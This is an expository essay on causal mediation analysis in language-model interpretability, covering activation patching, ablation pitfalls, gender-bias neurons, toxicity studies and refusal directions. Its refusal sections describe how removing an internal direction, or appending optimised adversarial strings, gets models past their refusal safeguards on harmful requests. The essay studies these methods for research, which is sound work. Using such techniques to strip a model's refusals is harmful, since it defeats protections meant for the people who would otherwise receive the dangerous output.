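Even with perfect reruns, a researcher has to decide what text to insert, because "longer reasoning" describes many different texts. The model might plan how to fulfil the request, consider objections to it, or rephrase the question. Suppose planning raises compliance by 30 points and considering objections lowers it by 20. If the extra reasoning produced by the elaborate prompt is planning in 80% of cases and objections in 20%, its average effect is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = +20 points. A researcher whose edits happen to have the opposite mix would find 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10 points, which is correct for those edits but doesn't describe how the elaborate prompt works.

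Statisticians usually assume that each treatment or mediator value has only one version. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026), for example, states this as a condition. Inserting the exact text that the model wrote under the other prompt comes closer to meeting this condition, but the result then reflects everything in that text, not just its length.

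The insertion may also change more than the mediator. Magnetic pulses to the brain don't always reach exactly the intended region, and a change to a network's activations may affect several properties at once. Blocking a mediator can also activate other pathways. Brian Egleston, a biostatistician who also took part in the discussion of the 2013 paper, gave the example of cancer drugs that block one biological pathway but work less well than hoped because the body achieves the same result by another. If a network has similar redundancy, researchers who remove a component will underestimate what it normally does.

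Manipulation checks guard against some of these errors. Researchers measure the mediator after the intervention to confirm that it changed by the intended amount, and measure other properties that should have stayed the same. Mahale recommends reporting how often an intervention changed the targeted step, because if a step always takes the same value, redrawing it will show no effect even if the step is important. Sham interventions also help. In the experiment on unfair offers, all participants wore the same apparatus and did not know whether it was stimulating them. For a language model, the equivalent would be an edit of the same size that should not affect the mediator. Passing these checks makes side effects less likely, but researchers can only check the properties they thought to measure.

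Another difficulty is that the inserted value may never occur naturally. Mealli objected that some subjects could never reach the value M(0) under treatment, and did not see how an outcome that never occurs in real life could describe how things work. A language model will process any text or activations researchers insert, but its answer may then reflect how unusual the combination of treatment and inserted value is.

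Mahale's chain shows how to look for this. Measuring the direct effect of the retrieval means changing it from 1 to 0 while the execution stays at 1, a combination that the chain would produce only 10% of the time. In the half of runs where the redrawn retrieval stays at 1, both values are 1, a combination that is 90% likely. Averaging over all runs gives 50% however reliable the copying is, which hides the problem. Researchers should therefore report how plausible the inserted value is in the runs that the intervention changed.

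For studies that only observe the mediator, unnatural values violate positivity, and no estimate is possible without extrapolation. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, use decision trees to find the affected cases. The trees divide the sample into groups by one or more background characteristics, and the method flags any group in which the mediator value of interest is too rare. They suggest a threshold of 5/(√n × ln n), where n is the number of cases. They applied the method to 6,224 students, of whom 1,175 had experienced violence as children, to study whether that experience would make students more violent towards partners if everyone were highly religious. The method flagged 14 groups. One contained 57 students with a particular combination of parental education, of whom only 2% were highly religious, just below the threshold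 of 2.1%.

Chatton and colleagues distinguish values that are missing by chance from those that are impossible. They judged that the gaps among the students arose by chance, since people with any level of parental education can be religious. With a language model, researchers can investigate which kind of gap they have by running the elaborate prompt many more times. If short reasoning appears in 3 of 1,000 runs, more runs will provide enough cases. If it never appears, the researchers may need to drop that request or ask a different causal question.

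### Splitting the treatment instead of setting the mediator

Researchers can avoid setting the mediator by splitting the treatment into components, whose effects statisticians call separable effects. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops this approach, which Robins and Richardson published in 2010. Its example is a trial in which giving up smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. If nicotine caused heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in smoke caused them only in other ways, nicotine-free cigarettes would separate the two routes. Researchers would not need to manipulate anyone's blood pressure, or even specify how they would do it.

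For the elaborate prompt, let R = 1 if it contains the ingredient that acts only through reasoning length, and D = 1 if it contains the ingredient that acts only by other routes. The original elaborate prompt has both and the plain prompt has neither. The separable indirect and direct effects are

SIE(d) = E[Y(D = d, R = 1) − Y(D = d, R = 0)]

SDE(r) = E[Y(D = 1, R = r) − Y(D = 0, R = r)]

An experiment with all four combinations measures these effects as simple differences. Suppose compliance is 20% with neither R nor D, 30% with R alone, 40% with D alone and 70% with both. The indirect effect is then 10 percentage points without D and 30 with it, so the total effect of 50 points can be split into 30 indirect and 20 direct, or 10 indirect and 40 direct. The model wrote every reasoning text in this experiment in response to the prompt it was given.

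The four-arm experiment also gives some evidence of whether each ingredient acts by only one route. If so, adding D should not change the distribution of reasoning lengths, and adding R should not change the answers among runs with the same D and the same length, provided researchers have accounted for whatever else influences both length and answer. Comparing runs of the same request controls for differences between requests, such as how ambiguous they are.

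Breum and colleagues show that the meaning of the separable effects depends on which component of the treatment influences a variable like L in the previous section, such as whether the model represents the request as fiction. If R influences L, then R's effect includes everything that happens because the model represents the request as fiction, including any influence on the answer that has nothing to do with length. Adding a third component for L would allow that pathway to be separated as well.

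### Testing whether a mediator explains everything

Some claims go further and hold that a mediator carries the whole effect. Huber and colleagues propose a test of such claims for experiments that randomise only the treatment. If the treatment has no direct effect and nothing unmeasured confounds the mediator and the outcome, then the treatment should provide no further information about the outcome once the mediator and the background characteristics are known:

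Y ⟂ X, given M and C

They applied the test to a trial of psychological therapy for mothers with depression in Pakistan and to an experiment in Saudi Arabia that gave people information about social norms on women's employment. The test rejected the joint hypothesis in both. A rejection means the treatment has a direct effect, the mediator is confounded, or both. In the first invented example of ambiguous and clear requests, the test would reject only because of confounding, since the prompt had no direct effect.

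Failing to reject is limited evidence, because the test can miss violations. The modified example, where the elaborate prompt acted only directly, would pass because compliance at each reasoning length was the same under both prompts. Huber and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that separate influences do not cancel exactly. Their test also covers only outcomes at mediator values that occurred, so it cannot detect a violation that appears only in the hybrid outcomes.

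Researchers who can set the mediator at random no longer need to test for both conditions at once. Random assignment removes the confounding, so if the prompt still affects compliance at a fixed reasoning length, either the prompt has a direct effect or the method of fixing the length works differently under the two prompts.

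## Gender bias and toxicity: interventions on neurons and attention heads

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought mediation analysis into the study of language models in 2020 with *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They wanted to know which parts of a network carry gender stereotypes from a prompt to the next word. They tested versions of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.6 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but researchers still use the same kind of intervention.

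GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, using weights that sum to 1 to set how much each token contributes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single number in a token's list at a given layer.

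### How patching measures direct and indirect effects

The treatment is a change of one word. "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that", and the outcome is the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". A ratio below 1 fits the stereotype of nurses as women. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a longer version of the same study, give the percentages for this example. The calculation for one neuron takes four runs:

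1. Run the nurse prompt. "He" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio is 0.14.
2. Run the man prompt. The probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
3. Run the nurse prompt again, but give the neuron the value it had in the man run. The proportional change from 0.14 is the natural indirect effect.
4. Run the man prompt again, but give the neuron the value it had in the nurse run. The proportional change from 0.14 is the natural direct effect.

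If the third run gave a ratio of 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. If the fourth gave 12.6, the direct effect would be 89. These invented values add up to 89.5, which is 3.1 less than the total effect. The gap arises because both effects use the nurse prompt as their reference, so their sum leaves out any interaction between the prompt and the neuron. For attention heads in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the two effects added up to roughly the total, which suggests such interactions were small.

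For a given pair of prompts and a given component, this calculation is exact. The network computes the same probabilities every time for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the outcome is a probability instead of a randomly drawn word. The researchers set the neuron's value themselves, so no hidden trait of the prompt can confound its effect on the outcome. They also observe the hybrid outcome directly, so they don't need the cross-world assumption.

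But the result applies only to the swap that the researchers made. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender and removes the occupation, so a neuron that represents medical work could have an indirect effect on the pronoun. Comparing "the nurse" with "the male nurse" could separate gender from occupation, because both phrases keep the occupation.

### Few components, or many acting together?

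Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random parameters, so the model must have learned the association in training. Patching all neurons necessarily reproduces the total effect, because it makes the run on the "nurse" prompt identical to the run on the "man" prompt. Patching 4% of neurons, chosen for their large individual effects, was enough to match it.

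More than half of these neurons were in the first two levels of the network, the word embeddings and the first layer. That is partly a consequence of the treatment, because a change of word first appears in the embeddings. But a change of word doesn't always produce such a strong concentration. When the researchers replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they", only about 30 of the 100 most influential neurons were in the first two levels.

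The effects of single neurons are a poor guide to their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the individual indirect effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. They conclude that neurons work together to amplify bias. The scale probably contributes to this gap, because effects are measured as proportional changes in a ratio, and proportional changes multiply. If ten neurons each raised the ratio by half, their individual effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, an effect of about 57. Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to other measures of bias, but whether components "interact" always depends on the scale.

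The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The treatment changed "she" to "he". Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. The other 134 may still have effects, because many heads reduce the overall effect when patched, and the positive and negative effects of the remaining heads can roughly cancel out.

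The main results for attention heads also come from selected sentences. The researchers removed sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. The average total effect was 0.249 for these 87 sentences and 0.115 for the full set. The calculation is still exact for each remaining sentence, but the averages describe sentences chosen because the model responded to them in the expected direction.

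### Conversation topic and toxicity

Researchers often search for the components responsible for toxic language by comparing many unrelated prompts. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, argue that the topic of a conversation can distort the results of this search. If political prompts lead to toxic answers more often than others, for instance, a component that responds to politics will seem responsible for toxicity.

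Suppose half of all prompts are political, and a neuron is active for 90% of these and 10% of the others. The model gives toxic answers to 20% of political prompts and 2% of the rest, whether or not the neuron is active. The model then gives toxic answers to 18.2% of prompts that activate the neuron (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%) and 3.8% of those that don't, but comparing prompts within each topic shows no difference. A researcher who looked only at the overall rates might select this neuron for removal, although removing it would not make toxic answers less common.

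Fotouhi and colleagues tested two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers sorted the prompts into three topics with a clustering algorithm and recorded the activations of each model's MLP blocks. They estimated indirect effects without any patching, by reweighting the observed cases to remove the association between prompts and topics. After reweighting, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the MLP blocks, especially in Bloomz. The researchers conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment.

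The argument about confounding is sound, but this evidence for the conclusion is weak. The three topics differed little in their rates of toxic answers (8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz), and three clusters may miss much of what distinguishes one subject from another. The method also has a problem with positivity, because a prompt fully determines the activations the model computes while reading it, so a given set of activations will rarely be possible under a different prompt. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and reduce both prompts and activations to 25 numbers each, which makes overlap more likely. But anything those numbers omit can still influence both the activations and the answer.

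Fotouhi and colleagues also compare their estimates with those from the same reweighting method without topics, so their results do not show how much topic distorts patching experiments. Topic cannot explain a patching effect when both prompts in a pair are about politics. If one is a toxic political prompt and the other is about gardening, patching still gives a correct causal effect, but the treatment includes the change of topic. The most useful test would be to silence the components that Fotouhi and colleagues identified and see whether toxicity falls, which they leave to future work. Ideally, it would compare components chosen with and without the adjustment, on new prompts from several topics.

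### A 2026 claim about harmful answers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, avoid much of the topic problem by using matched pairs. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart that differs in only a few keywords. They ran six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the harmful requests, replaced some activations with those from the harmless runs, and measured how much closer the prediction for the next token came to that of the harmless run:

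Indirect effect = ‖P(harmful) − P(harmless)‖ − ‖P(patched) − P(harmless)‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next tokens, which is at most 2. Late layers generally had positive effects and final layers negative ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effects of late MLP blocks reached about 0.15, while those of most attention blocks were near zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful content arises in late layers, mainly through failures of MLP blocks, and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate.

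The outcome they measured does not support this conclusion, because a smaller distance to the harmless run does not necessarily mean a less harmful answer. Suppose a model starts its answer to the harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Here" 10% of the time, and these figures are reversed for the harmless request. The distance between the two runs is 1.6. If patching changes the probabilities to 50% each, the distance falls to 0.8 and the indirect effect is +0.8, but the model is now more likely to comply with a harmful request. A large positive effect here would identify components that contribute to refusal.

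Ganguli and Moraffah write that their whole-layer intervention replaced all hidden states in a layer. If that means the complete residual stream at every token, all later computation would match the harmless run, and every layer would show the largest possible effect. The near-zero effects in the middle layers suggest that the intervention replaced something narrower, or that the two runs did not line up token by token. Readers need to know which explanation is right to identify the mediator.

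The claim about a sparse gate has the least support. Ganguli and Moraffah patched small blocks of adjacent neurons and found no statistically significant effect for individual blocks, which they interpret as evidence that few neurons are involved. But if a few neurons controlled the answer, some blocks should have had large effects. Small effects everywhere are at least as consistent with many neurons acting together, as in GPT-2. A better experiment would patch groups of neurons jointly, let the model write complete answers, and have judges rate how harmful those answers are. It would also separate requests the model normally refuses from those it normally fulfils.

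### Patching through a dormant pathway

Many researchers now patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, instead of individual neurons or whole layers. Patching along a direction changes the activations only as much as needed to give this combination its value from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

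They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no influence on the output and the second is zero for every input, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, so the patch looks completely successful even though h₃ has not changed.

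The patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ can influence the output, although neither unit does both. The patch also violates positivity. Since h₂ is always zero in normal runs, h₁ + h₂ always equals h₁ − h₂. The patch raises the sum to 5 and leaves the difference at 1, which no input can do. The calculated indirect effect is correct for this artificial state, but it does not show how the network normally copies numbers.

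Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Their task asks the model to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP block that would make the model favour "John". They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

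| What was patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Share of answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

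The direction in the MLP block seems to carry almost half of the preference, but patching the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence of its own also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so patching along a direction can identify a pathway that the model normally uses.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the obviously correct direction in the tiny network would also fail the second check. Patching h₃ gives 5, but they calculate only 1.8 after removing the part that cannot affect the output. That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length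 one, as patching along a direction normally requires, it gives 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so this check cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network.

They also consider 4.2% changed answers a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as about 85% in a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in advance by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. The low rate weakens the example as a warning about published findings, which usually report higher rates, but it does not affect the comparison with the whole MLP block. That comparison is a simple check that researchers can run whenever they find a promising direction.

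### Compensation by later layers

Ablation, the removal of a component, can have the opposite problem and make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first is the layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next token, with all other layers unchanged. The second is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

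The second measure was usually smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention block in layer 20. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less. If a layer contributes 3 points and later layers make up for 2 of them, ablating it lowers the score by only 1 point.

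Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensated when individual attention heads were ablated on general text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it more than replaced the head's lost contribution. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore poor evidence that the component normally does little. To check for this, researchers can also measure the component's direct contribution, or hold later layers at their original values during the ablation.

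### Unnatural values and three kinds of ablation

Patched activations can also fall outside the range a model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero, both (r, 0) and (0, r) are natural points. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from zero and therefore outside the circle. They prove that, for almost any shape, exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural range.

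Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on real networks: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They stress that this doesn't make the findings wrong. The unnatural part of an activation is harmless for claims about the output if later computations don't depend on it, but it can make a false explanation look correct if it activates a normally inactive pathway, as in the tiny network. They also adapted a training method to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter language model it did so without making the interventions less accurate.

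The choice of replacement value also matters for ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from another prompt. Suppose a component has the value 6 for harmful requests and 4 for harmless ones, both kinds are equally common, and the model refuses if the value exceeds 4.5. On a harmful request, zero ablation sets the value to 0 and the model does not refuse, while mean ablation sets it to 5 and the model still refuses. Resample ablation prevents the refusal if the other prompt is harmless, which gives a value of 4, but not if it is harmful, which gives 6.

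| Intervention | Value of the component | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Refuses |
| Zero ablation | 0 | Complies |
| Mean ablation | 5 | Refuses |
| Resample ablation | 4 or 6 | Complies half the time |
| Patching from a matched harmless request | 4 | Complies |

These results are all correct, but they measure different effects. Zero and mean ablation set the mediator to one fixed value for every case, as in a controlled direct effect, and neither 0 nor 5 occurs naturally here. Resample ablation draws natural values from a mixture of prompts, which resembles an interventional effect. Only patching from the matched request gives the hybrid outcome that defines a natural indirect effect. Resampling also adds noise. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that single replacements varied considerably.

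### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers on the internal workings of models state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They first selected ten well-known papers, including the one on dormant pathways, that covered four kinds of methods. One person coded each paper for the claim in its abstract, whether the main text stated identification assumptions, and whether the researchers tested them. The coder also noted whether the paper treated a performance measure, such as the size of a patching effect, as proof of a causal explanation.

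Six of the ten papers discussed some of their identification assumptions, but none had a section on them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the causal claim, though three included a partial check. Five relied on a performance measure without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They again found no paper with a section on identification assumptions, and 19 to 26 papers relied on a performance measure, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic information such as the year and venue. Readers can rarely tell from an abstract whether a paper has a particular section, so finding none in 30 is weak evidence about the full texts. The ten papers in the first audit are better evidence, but Lin and Liu did not choose them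 at random.

The coders also disagreed often. They gave the same label for disclosure of assumptions in 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for disclosure and 0.43 for reliance on a performance measure. Lin and Liu see the disagreement about disclosure as a sign that papers are unclear about their assumptions, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

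In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers. They distinguish three levels of evidence: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. They assigned common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to these levels. By their count, the wording of about half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They acknowledge that researchers may use these verbs by convention without intending the stronger meaning, so the result shows how readers might misunderstand the claims, not that half of the findings are false.

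Showing that patching some components changes a model's behaviour does not establish that those components are the mechanism. Patching other components might produce the same change, and the behaviour might survive without the ones the researchers patched. Similarly, if a model refuses when researchers add a direction to its activations, this proves that they can control refusal in this way, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

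Joshi and colleagues are stricter than necessary in one respect. They classify patching as evidence about interventions and say that counterfactual claims require a model that specifies what stays fixed. For a frozen network and a single prompt, researchers can keep everything else fixed and run the counterfactual case, as Vig and colleagues did. It is harder to generalize from one prompt to others, and to move from claims about a set of numbers to claims about a concept such as gender or harmfulness.

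### Whether practical usefulness is enough

Some researchers think the field should worry less about such questions. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge research on model internals by its success at well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, a developer who wants less toxic answers should silence the suspected components and measure the result. If toxicity falls on new prompts and the model otherwise works as well as before, the edit is useful, whether or not those components normally mediate toxicity.

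This is a reasonable position for claims about the edit itself. A randomised comparison of the original and edited models identifies the effect of the edit without any assumption about mediation, and the measured effect already includes compensation by later layers. Lin and Liu accept a similar point, since they would require a statement of assumptions only from papers that make causal claims about mechanisms.

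Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task is informative only if it carries over to other situations. They cite edits to models' factual knowledge that failed when researchers rephrased the question, and activation classifiers that became unreliable on new kinds of data. More testing can reveal such failures, but no test set includes every prompt that users will write. If the silenced components respond to politics, for example, the edit might reduce toxicity in political conversations but not insults in an argument over football. A developer who knew what those components normally do could predict this failure and test for it before release.

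## Refusal: an internal direction and the wording of the answer

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies have looked for what produces the refusal inside a model. The best-known study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), reports that one direction in the activations controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. In this claim, the treatment X is harmful content in the request, the mediator M is the value of the activations along that direction, and the outcome Y is refusal.

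### Finding, removing and adding the direction

The 13 models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. At a given layer and token position, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, r, is called the difference in means. Its direction is the one along which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them.

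They computed r at every layer and at each formatting token after the user's instruction, then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose one candidate. They chose the direction whose removal most reduced the probability that an answer to a harmful prompt would begin with a typical refusal word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Adding the direction also had to cause refusals, and removing it had to leave harmless answers mostly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the word "I".

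Removal sets the value along the direction to zero at every layer and token. Addition adds r to the activations at one layer. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Removal led them to answer harmful requests, and addition led them to refuse harmless ones. After addition, for example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed after removal, so the intervention did not simply damage the models.

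On another set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B, but only from 0% to 4.4% in Llama 2 70B. These runs included each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without that prompt, the share in Llama 2 70B after removal was 62.9%. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but Llama 2 70B with its system prompt almost never gave harmful answers after the direction was removed.

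### The missing run

Both interventions set M directly without changing the prompt, so they show that changing M changes Y. Using the difference in means gives some protection against dormant pathways, because a unit with the same average activation for harmful and harmless prompts contributes nothing to r.

Saying that the direction mediates refusal is a stronger claim, because it means that harmful content causes refusal by raising the value along r. Removing r does not measure this effect, because removal sets the value to zero, and harmless prompts need not have a value of zero. Adding r comes closer. Since r is as long as the average gap between the harmful and harmless prompts, adding it gives a harmless prompt roughly the value of a harmful one, at least at the layer and token where r was computed. But the two sets of prompts were not matched, so r contains every average difference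 between them, including differences in topic and phrasing.

The run that would measure mediation needs pairs of requests with the same structure and number of tokens, one harmful and one harmless. Let x₁ and x₀ be their activations at the same layer and token, and r̂ the direction scaled to length one. Researchers would patch the harmful request along this direction, using the value from the harmless one:

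x′ = x₁ + [r̂ · (x₀ − x₁)] r̂

Suppose a model refuses 96% of the harmful requests, 4% of the harmless ones, and 30% of the harmful requests with the harmless value inserted. Then NIE(1) is 96 − 30 = 66 percentage points and NDE(0) is 30 − 4 = 26, so more than a quarter of the effect of harmful content does not pass through the direction. Inserting the harmful value into the harmless requests would give NIE(0). Researchers would also have to state which layers and tokens they changed, because later layers can compensate for the change.

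In one case, Arditi and colleagues did measure how the input affects M, the value along the direction. They studied a string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when the string is appended to a harmful request. The string lowered M to about the level of harmless prompts, whereas random strings of the same length did not. Other experiments show that M affects Y. As with the requests about fiction and code, these two findings together are not a measurement of the indirect effect. Restoring M to its original value while the string is present would show how much of the string's effect passes through the direction.

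### Why "necessary" and "sufficient" do not imply "unique"

An invented network with two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, shows why one direction can pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests without being the only one. The network refuses when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 9. A harmful request sets both numbers to 8, and a harmless one sets both to 2.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 8 | 8 | 16 | Refuses |
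| Harmless request | 2 | 2 | 4 | Complies |
| Harmful request, h₁ removed | 0 | 8 | 8 | Complies |
| Harmless request, 6 added to h₁ | 8 | 2 | 10 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, h₁ taken from the harmless one | 2 | 8 | 10 | Refuses |

Removing h₁ prevents refusal and adding to it causes refusal. The same is true of h₂ and of every direction that combines the two with nonnegative weights, including the difference in means, which weights them equally. A researcher could therefore call any of these directions necessary and sufficient for refusal.

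The last row shows how removal can mislead. Setting h₁ to zero stops the refusal, but giving it the value from the harmless request does not, so NIE(1) for h₁ is zero. NIE(0) is 100 points, because the model refuses the harmless request when h₁ is given its value from the harmful one. As with the patient who takes aspirin, the indirect effect depends on the reference value, and neither removing nor adding h₁ would reveal this.

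### Families of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that real models also have many directions that control refusal. They used optimisation rather than comparing averages, adjusting a direction until adding it caused refusal and removing it prevented refusal without changing harmless answers. They then extended the method to look for cones. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights, like the quarter-plane between h₁ and h₂.

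Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions controlled refusal in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models, so the maximum of five depends on how much control one requires.

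Cones rule out a unique direction, but they don't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The invented network, for example, has a two-dimensional cone but only one decision rule. Looking for stronger evidence, Wollschläger and colleagues first showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because removing one changed how strongly the activations aligned with the other in later layers. They then found several directions that did not affect each other this way at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together weakened refusal further, and removing four or more weakened it more than removing the difference in means.

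They take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. But h₁ and h₂ would also pass these tests, since removing one leaves the other unchanged and removing both lowers the sum further. The results show that refusal has several independent inputs, which may still feed into one decision.

Because an optimiser found these directions, they could also work through pathways that the model does not normally use. To test whether input text can affect them at all, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings to lower the value along one of the independent directions and make the model comply. The model complied in 36% of cases, about as often as when they removed the direction, so input text can change the value along this direction. The result does not show whether ordinary harmful requests cause refusal by changing that value. The run with matched pairs would determine this for each direction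 in turn.

### Judging harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They could hardly distinguish these possibilities with their prompts, because they had filtered out harmful requests that a model was likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied these exceptions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the instruction, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. The model thus seems to encode harm at the first position and whether it will refuse at the second.

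Zhao and colleagues computed one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2, they reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

To separate the roles of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers followed each request by asking the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". With the harmfulness direction added, it answers "Certainly", but with the refusal direction added, it still generally answers "No". The first result is strong evidence, because a direction that merely promoted the words of a refusal would not produce "Certainly". The second result is weaker evidence,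 because adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This direction therefore pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, which could hide a change in its judgement of harm. Asking for neutral answers, such as the names of two colours, would avoid this problem.

These findings suggest a chain in which harmful content raises the harmfulness signal, which raises the refusal signal, which causes the refusal. To test this chain, researchers could add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations on a harmless request while holding the component along the refusal direction at its original value. If the model still refused, the harmfulness signal would be affecting the answer through something other than the refusal signal.

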